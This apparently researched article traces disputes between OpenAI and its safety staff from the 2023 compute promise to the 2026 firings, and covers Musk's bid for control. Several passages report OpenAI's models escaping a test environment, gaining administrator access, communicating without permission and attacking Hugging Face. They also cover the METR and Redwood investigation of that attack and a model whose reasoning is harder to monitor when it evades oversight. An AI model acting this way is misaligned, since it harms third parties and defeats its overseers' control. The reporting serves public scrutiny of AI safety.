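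In 2023, OpenAI promised its alignment initiative "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Aschenbrenner said OpenAI made the promise because something else would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research, and that it used the promise to recruit people.

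*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to that share. The team got a much smaller share of the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. It could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but the sources said executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

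One of the sources said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. The table shows three ways the team thought the 20% could be interpreted. The figures are percentages of a year's use of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
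| Very little at first, most of it in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

OpenAI clearly fell short under the first reading. Under the third, it could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still had three years to keep the promise. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's total had doubled every year, 20% of the July 2023 amount would have been only 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

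The announcement also said many teams would contribute to the problem, so OpenAI might have counted their work towards the 20%. But the repeated refusals make it hard to believe that executives were just saving the team's share for later. Aschenbrenner, who spoke under his own name, said OpenAI had decided not to keep the commitment. He thought people could reasonably disagree about how much computing power the research deserved, and objected mainly to OpenAI making a public promise and then dropping it.

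### Sutskever and Leike resign

According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever did not return to work after the board crisis of November 2023, although he formally remained an employee. His absence left the team without anyone influential enough to win arguments over chips. Five sources said the team's chip shortage got worse after the crisis. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start, which would suggest ordinary competition for resources rather than revenge for Sutskever's vote against Altman.

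Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Sutskever's farewell message was friendly and expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe AI. The message is weak evidence of what he thought because, according to a journalist quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), he and OpenAI had agreed not to criticise each other.

Leike was much more direct. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and wanted it to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research. Goldman (2024) reported that Leike still ended by telling OpenAI's employees he was counting on them to change its culture.

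Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had to "keep elevating" its safety work. They said the company would focus on rigorously testing the models it was developing, with less emphasis on theoretical ways to make future models safe. That strategy is defensible because researchers can check their ideas against an existing model. But Altman and Brockman didn't address the complaint about chips, and the Superalignment team had also been doing experiments, including work published in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

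OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, said some were able to continue similar research there.

### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

By then OpenAI had already dismissed Aschenbrenner. In 2023 he had written in an internal memo that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important technical secrets. He told Patel that he first showed the memo to colleagues and a few leaders, most of whom found it helpful. A few weeks later, a major security incident prompted him to also share it with "a couple of board members."

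By his account, the directors pressed executives about security, the executives were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and human resources gave him an official warning. He said someone from human resources told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. He also admitted he could have been more diplomatic.

It isn't clear which incident he meant. A *New York Times* article, republished by The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), linked the memo to an intrusion in early 2023, in which a hacker read employees' discussions of OpenAI's technology. Executives told staff about it that April but did not inform the public or the police. According to CryptoSlate, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the newspaper that the company had dealt with this incident and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined. If so,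 it can't be the incident that followed his memo.

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. An anonymous source told Woo and Palazzolo of The Information that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He said that when he asked what was confidential in the rest, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He didn't consider this secret, because the Superalignment announcement had already given a four-year timetable.

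He said OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation, because he couldn't at first remember who had received the document. A company lawyer had asked him about his views on AI, his activities during the board crisis, and whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI. He and Leike were among the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding the board's resignation.

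The two sides disagree about how much the memo mattered. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him it would have warned him rather than fired him if it had not already given him a warning over the memo. Bourgeois said that OpenAI appreciated the concerns he had raised and that this "did not lead to his separation". Aschenbrenner is the only source for what OpenAI told him when it dismissed him, and he has an obvious interest in how people see the dismissal.

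Both statements could be true in a narrow sense. OpenAI may have dismissed him for sharing the document, and punished him more harshly because he had already been warned. But if it warned him for writing to directors, as he says, it punished him for using one of the few ways a part-time board can learn what executives haven't told it. Bourgeois's reported replies did not deny the warning.

### How the exit agreements worked

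Employees who left OpenAI also had to consider whether what they said could cost them money. Much of their pay was vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that could be worth millions of dollars.

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release, a contract giving up legal claims against the company. The release included a non-disparagement agreement. According to Vox's Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quoted, this banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and even from admitting that the agreement existed.

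The pressure to sign came from OpenAI's separation letter, which told departing employees that they had to sign the release within 60 days to keep their vested equity, according to a Vox report quoted in a blog post by Hasnain. An employee who refused could lose all of that equity, as could one who signed and later criticised the company.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it tried to build artificial general intelligence. In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz, he said that he and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical. Aschenbrenner, whose equity hadn't vested yet, also refused to sign. OpenAI had offered him close to $1 million in equity if he did.

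Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left. On 18 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and "did not know this was happening" but should have. Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he wrote.

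On 22 May Vox published documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Gizmodo reported that they showed Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. People do sign standard documents without reading them closely, so Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew, only that he could have found out. Kwon's explanation is weaker, because the separation letter he signed plainly stated the 60-day condition and what employees would lose.

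Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the contracts at a meeting that day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee (NBC Los Angeles, 2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said this released most former employees. Kokotajlo kept his equity after all.

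OpenAI did follow through on the withdrawal, but its letters to former employees differed, according to accounts Mowshowitz collected from them. Some said that OpenAI was releasing them from the clause, and others only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, asked for permission before telling anyone about his release because he thought he might still have to keep the original agreement secret.

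OpenAI also kept some financial power over people who had left. CNBC found that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of their equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. A company document let OpenAI buy back a former employee's interest at "fair market value" whenever it chose. Some equity holders worried that OpenAI could pay them nothing, because they had told the tax authorities that their equity was worth $0 when they received it. OpenAI replied that it had never required anyone to sell at $0.

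Even so, most people may have kept quiet for reasons other than the threat to their equity. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said she had signed the release but never worried about losing money by speaking. She thought researchers held back more because of confidentiality agreements, and because an AI company could stop collaborating with them or make life harder for their colleagues. The May 2024 changes addressed neither concern.

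### A Right to Warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

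The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. They would not forbid staff to criticise them over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would create a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
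4. They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI had already promised most of what the first demand asked for, at least on paper. The fourth caused the most argument. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, supported some protection for whistleblowers but wrote that this demand would give safety staff "carte blanche" to reveal secrets on their own judgement. Some of those secrets could be dangerous, and he expected product teams to stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, saying that her colleagues had asked for her views on launches knowing she might delay them. But her example involved objections raised inside a company, which a team may tolerate more easily than a leak.

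The letter accepted that staff should use an anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. Until then, they would remain free to go public. OpenAI had a hotline for anonymous complaints, but the letter's wording allowed an employee to decide that it wasn't adequate. Mowshowitz supported the first three demands and thought the fourth went too far, although he considered it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who raised an alarm.

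Critics also objected that the signatories revealed very little. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found only one specific complaint in the *New York Times* report that accompanied the letter. Kokotajlo said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" was crucial.

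Confidentiality agreements partly explain the letter's lack of detail, since the signatories were asking for permission to say more. Nanda, however, wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers, and had signed because he thought every leading company should protect people who did. The letter is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI was hiding a particular danger, but its argument that ordinary whistleblower protections were too narrow didn't depend on such evidence. Some states have since passed laws for AI companies.

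### How many safety staff left?

The best-known estimate of how many safety staff left OpenAI comes from Kokotajlo, who had himself left four months before he gave it. In August 2024 he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 remained. He based these figures on his own knowledge of colleagues, not on a company list. Goldman named eight people who had left after Sutskever and Leike did, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

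By May, Kahn had counted at least six safety researchers who had left various teams, besides Sutskever and Leike. That count and Kokotajlo's cover overlapping periods, so they can't simply be added. Neither includes everyone who worked on the safety of existing products. Kokotajlo's figures suggest that OpenAI lost nearly half of a small group that studied long-term dangers, but not nearly half of all its safety staff.

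Kokotajlo did not know why each person had left, and described them as "individually giving up." He suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to building artificial general intelligence and was not ready for it. Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought these fears were exaggerated and the technology was decades away. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. This does not prove Kokotajlo's larger fears, but it makes research on controlling such models look much less premature than it did to those critics in 2024.

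Kokotajlo also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about risks, which had a "chilling effect" on those who tried to publish. He warned remaining staff about groupthink, because the majority view and employees' own incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company. Each critic who resigned made that majority larger. Some of them could now speak more freely, but they lost access to the test results, meetings and internal discussions that would have shown them whether OpenAI was improving.

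## Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in 2026?

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI said that the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had broken its policies, which they denied. The dispute was over what safety staff may tell outsiders, whereas the safety staff who left in 2024 had quarrelled with OpenAI mainly over priorities, chips and contracts.

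That summer, in the lead-up to the dispute, OpenAI let outsiders investigate an attack by its own models and then released a model whose reasoning was harder to check.

### A new safety chief and a late discovery

OpenAI reorganised its safety teams just before it discovered the attack. In early July Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), based on reporting by *Wired*.

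Chen said OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Staff who work beside the people training a model may well hear about problems sooner, but they also report to an executive who has to keep the research moving.

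Heidecke can't have left because of the attack on Hugging Face, since he announced his departure before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. The reorganisation may have influenced him, but Chen's reasons for merging the teams are not evidence of why Heidecke left.

OpenAI was slow to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which it disclosed on 21 July. Hugging Face had announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence implicating its own models, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

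### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI invited two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what had happened. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

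OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that a model first gained administrator access to one of the affected systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, which probably explains why the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had provided only a week of data. The investigation did not cover the period before 26 June, although the models had been communicating without permission since May, or the period after 13 July, when they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems.

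METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the models had done and why. OpenAI requested the one about whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had handled the incident. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that OpenAI staff had missed warning signs in May, June and early July, but the outsiders were not asked to explain why.

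OpenAI gave the investigators more access during the investigation. It had planned a single two-day visit and at first gave them about 285 records of individual models' actions and reasoning. METR told OpenAI that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and by the last visit they had about 1,300 records. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" during that visit, so the public would probably have received a less accurate account if the investigation had ended on schedule.

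OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms. It limited the published report to 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

Some of these limits have innocent explanations. OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, and it said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to the main model involved. METR called OpenAI very forthcoming. But METR acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions.

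Jackson and Ford credited OpenAI for inviting independent researchers, but objected that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". According to Senator Blumenthal's office, other researchers soon found that AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether METR and Redwood had received any data about this activity. If they hadn't, the limits on the investigation had kept them from seeing a substantial part of what the models did.

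Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI. The investigators could not directly access relevant data on OpenAI's systems and had to request it, so they needed help from employees who knew what data existed.

### Why Astra's design divided people who had agreed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after METR's report. Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had disclosed that the new model was "less monitorable", citing a post on X by Korbak, who still worked at OpenAI. TNW (2026), a technology news site, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight, and that OpenAI described this as an open research priority.

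Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another AI model can check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of cheating. METR's investigators used the chain of thought to work out why OpenAI's models had joined the attack.

But writing out every step restricts a model. It writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If it chooses from 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the internal calculations behind it involve thousands of numbers. A designer can let the model repeat some of those calculations before it writes anything, so that it solves more of the problem without words. The model may then perform better, but fewer of its steps appear in the text, which makes it harder to see where a wrong answer came from.

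It isn't certain that a change like this made Astra harder to monitor. On 1 September The Information reported on the technique behind the model and the concerns it had raised. Blumenthal asked OpenAI about "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", terms for repeated internal calculation of this sort. According to TNW, other reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately limited visibility to improve the model's capabilities, but the company had not confirmed this. Korbak had been trying to identify the cause of the decline.

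The people on both sides had publicly agreed that monitorability was worth protecting. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called it a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its co-authors included Wang, Chen and Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Miles Wang and colleagues, April 2026) described it as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. Its co-authors included Pachocki and Glaese.

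Pachocki responded to the reports about Astra by saying he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Companies might adopt a risky design simply because they believe a competitor already has. Korbak, Wang and Balesni later argued that companies should not further reduce monitorability while they still rely on it for safety. An executive could share their concern and still release a model that is somewhat harder to monitor, if other safeguards seem sufficient or competitors seem likely to use the same technique anyway.

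Balesni was working on commitments between companies that would address the second reason. A company could more easily give up a design that improves performance if its competitors gave it up too. Blumenthal's letter also refers to warnings from safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for the Hugging Face investigation, that changes in Astra could make a similar incident harder to investigate.

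### What OpenAI told each researcher

Korbak had worked at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He joined OpenAI to study monitorability and co-wrote its safety strategy. He said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). By his account, the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

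Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. She interned at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025. She co-led the company's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for managing the speed of AI development. Pacing the Frontier, a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed, popularised the term. According to Wang, OpenAI said it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email.

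Balesni helped found Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in 2023. At OpenAI he tested whether models behaved as intended, studied monitorability and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that he believed the company had dismissed all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). His view of the company's motive can't be compared directly with the reasons Korbak and Wang say they received.

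OpenAI has given one general reason for all three dismissals. On 1 October it said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

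OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. By 9 October, it had not disclosed what information the researchers had allegedly mishandled, who had received it or which policy they had allegedly broken.

### The letter of 8 October

The researchers replied in a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, do not ask for their jobs back. They ask OpenAI to do three things:

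1. Keep its public commitment to place outside safety auditors inside the company. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR or restrict what auditors could see.
2. Preserve the monitorability of its most capable models, and support agreements across the industry to do the same.
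3. Publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and state clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

They also asked OpenAI to circulate the letter among its staff.

Much of the letter answers rumours. The researchers deny being the source for The Information's article and say it damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also deny telling the media about their dismissals. They mention allegations about "a shared board-level memo" and say nobody at OpenAI had raised these with them, so they had no chance to respond.

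Their denial of the main accusation is less absolute: "at no point do we believe" they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. By their account, Korbak made every effort to follow OpenAI's policies at the time, and Balesni discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

The letter gives the most detail about Wang. An executive had given her access to an email account so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT did not. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she accidentally opened a sensitive one. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

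| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI limited the dates METR could investigate and could redact its report | Confirmed | METR published the terms |
| Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor | Confirmed | OpenAI disclosed it at the release, according to Blumenthal and TNW |
| A change in design caused the decline | Unknown | Press reports suggested it; OpenAI had not confirmed it when TNW reported |
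| The three researchers broke clear policies | Disputed | OpenAI says its investigation found this; they say they followed the norms of the time |
| OpenAI dismissed Korbak for how he communicated with METR | Unknown | Korbak says OpenAI told him so; OpenAI has not given a specific reason |
| Wang opened a sensitive email meant for an executive | Confirmed | The researchers' letter acknowledges it |
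| She opened it by accident | Unknown | Only the researchers' account is public |
| One of the three was The Information's source | Unknown | They deny it; nobody has publicly identified the source |
| OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety first | Disputed | Balesni believes so; OpenAI says the decision was not about safety concerns |

### What could Korbak tell METR?

An employee who helps an outside investigator has to discuss things the company normally keeps secret. If the investigator asks why a set of records seems incomplete, the employee might have to explain how a colleague chose them to answer properly, and could reveal an internal system or an unreleased model. The employee might think such questions were the whole purpose of the visit, while a company lawyer might consider the answer an unauthorised disclosure.

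OpenAI's right to redact METR's report doesn't resolve this disagreement. It let the company control what METR published, but by then METR's investigators had already heard whatever employees told them. OpenAI might not have wanted the investigators to know some of it, even if it was never published.

The researchers wrote that internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the investigation, and METR's timetable makes this plausible. METR and OpenAI agreed on the scope on 29 July, the day the first visit began. Over the next two and a half weeks, OpenAI arranged two more visits and handed over about a thousand more records. Someone had to approve each step, probably in a hurry, and some approvals may have been oral. Korbak could have believed he had approval that OpenAI later found no record of, or he could have shared something that no manager would have approved.

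Balesni's work posed a similar difficulty. Companies can't promise to avoid a design without describing it to each other, and the description may show a competitor what one of them has built. Removing sensitive details reduces that risk, but colleagues may disagree about which details are sensitive. His account is easier to check than Korbak's because he says directors and executives knew about his work, and they could say whether they did and whether they understood what he was sharing.

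OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing rules on confidential information. It can't exempt safety staff, who often know about unreleased models and serious weaknesses. All three researchers had also worked for organisations that study AI safety, and people can easily tell a trusted former colleague more than their job requires. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for saying little about former employees, so its silence doesn't show its case is weak.

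Even so, OpenAI described the policies as clear, and it could probably publish the relevant passages without revealing a secret or discussing anyone's conduct. Knowing when OpenAI wrote them would also help. A rule that existed before METR arrived would support the company, while one from August or September would support the researchers' complaint that OpenAI punished them for conduct it had recently considered normal.

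Proof that the researchers broke a rule would not explain why OpenAI dismissed them instead of warning them. A pattern of violations could justify dismissal, but the only violation anyone has described in detail is Wang's, and she says it was an accident that she reported at once. Unless OpenAI knows of more serious conduct, its response was very harsh.

It is also odd that OpenAI dismissed three people at the same time for what seem to be different reasons. If OpenAI was looking for The Information's source, it might have examined many employees' messages and found unrelated violations. That would fit both sides' accounts, but nobody has confirmed it. Balesni's explanation fits too, since all three worked on making models easier to check or on restraining their development. But hundreds of employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, so support for slower development can't by itself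 explain why OpenAI chose these three.

OpenAI's 2024 dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner also involved a document he had shared with outside researchers, and outsiders could not see the evidence in that case either. The Safety and Security Committee can judge the 2026 case better than outsiders can, because it can require reports from management. It could compare what the researchers sent with the rules in force when they sent it, and ask their managers what the managers had approved.

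The researchers said that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, and the colleagues have not described this fear publicly under their own names. But the effect is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Employees have good reason to volunteer less information if they know that a colleague lost his job after talking to an auditor but don't know what he did wrong.

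OpenAI kept working with METR, and in November named it as one of four embedded assessors. METR's staff will still need OpenAI's employees to tell them what to ask for.

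## What happens when a founder or parent company holds control?

At OpenAI, directors, executives, staff, investors and two attorneys general all have some power over the company, and much of the conflict has been about who should prevail. At xAI, Google and Meta, it is clear who makes the final decision. OpenAI might have become such a company in 2017, when Elon Musk asked for control, but his co-founders refused.

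### Musk's terms for OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Musk was its biggest donor. By the summer of 2017, he, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had agreed that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and that a for-profit company was the next step. They spent about six weeks negotiating over who would control that company. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails in response to Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI chose which to release, so the selection favours its side, but several of the most important terms are in Musk's own words.

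Musk wanted to be chief executive, own 50% to 60% of the shares and appoint four directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had one seat each. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members.

| Size of the board | Directors Musk could appoint | Their share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
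| 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 12 | 4 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% |

However, Musk also proposed that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore block a newcomer, so Musk's four could have held the board at seven and kept his majority indefinitely. He thought this would never happen, because in his experience good directors were reasonable and a single vote was almost never decisive. Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk said he needed control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg Government. Altman also said that when the co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk suggested that he might pass it to his children.

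Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, but on 20 September 2017 they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", warning that the structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control. They pointed out that he had also said he hated being a chief executive, yet had insisted on the title so that everyone would know who was in charge.

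Brockman and Sutskever also rejected Musk's argument that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They wrote that the company would be "much more important than any individual" once it was close to building AGI. The threat of resignation protects staff only while the company depends on them, and Brockman and Sutskever expected that dependence to end just when control mattered most.

The email criticised everyone involved. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had kept quiet for fear of losing Musk, and that the prospect of valuable shares had made them careless about control. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* highlighted a passage in which they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement either, and asked why he so badly wanted to be chief executive.

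Musk replied nine minutes later. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever made a firm commitment to stay. By OpenAI's account, his terms in October were two more board seats for himself, a promise from both men not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff. They never agreed to these terms, which would have required them to give up, at least for a while, the power to leave that Musk had said protected them.

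Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, but the team did not want to work there. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and in February he left its board.

Musk says his co-founders deceived him. He testified that he began to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the negotiations, and that he thought his share of the company should reflect that he was its largest backer. His best evidence comes from Brockman's private notes of November 2017, which his lawyers obtained for the lawsuit. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also predicted that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company without him.

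OpenAI replies in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's October terms and thought it would be dishonest to accept them and then create a for-profit company anyway. It says that he and Sutskever therefore did not accept, and that Musk already knew which structure they preferred. OpenAI acknowledges that the founders privately considered removing Musk from the board, but says they decided this would be wrong. The notes show that Brockman had a bad conscience and was less than open with Musk, but not that he told Musk anything false.

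### What the jury did not decide

Musk founded xAI in 2023, sued OpenAI in 2024 and made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of it in 2025. He failed to gain control, but a victory in the lawsuit would have changed the company's leadership. He had asked for the removal of Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles, the reversal of OpenAI's restructuring, and tens of billions of dollars in damages.

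On 18 May 2026 nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had three years to sue, Fortune (2026) reported, and the deadline applied to both remaining claims: that OpenAI had broken the terms of a charitable trust, and that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves.

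The jurors did not say whether either claim was true. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival should count against him. So no court has ruled on whether OpenAI's founders were entitled to turn a charity's project into a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

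The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. He is right that the jury never ruled on his main accusation, so the verdict doesn't support his claim that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity either. His appeal looks difficult because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said she had been prepared "to dismiss on the spot" because there was so much evidence for the jury's finding.

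### xAI's co-founders leave

Musk started xAI with eleven co-founders, including prominent researchers from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceX, which he also controls, bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. By the end of March, all eleven co-founders had left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

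| Co-founder | When they left | Stated reason or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Mid-2024 | Joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Unclear |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Health |
| Tony Wu | February 2026 | Said it was time for his "next chapter" |
| Jimmy Ba | February 2026 | Said it was time to "recalibrate" |
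| Toby Pohlen, Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang | By mid-March 2026 | Unclear |
| Manuel Kroiss | March 2026 | Unclear |
| Ross Nordeen | 27 March 2026 | Unclear |

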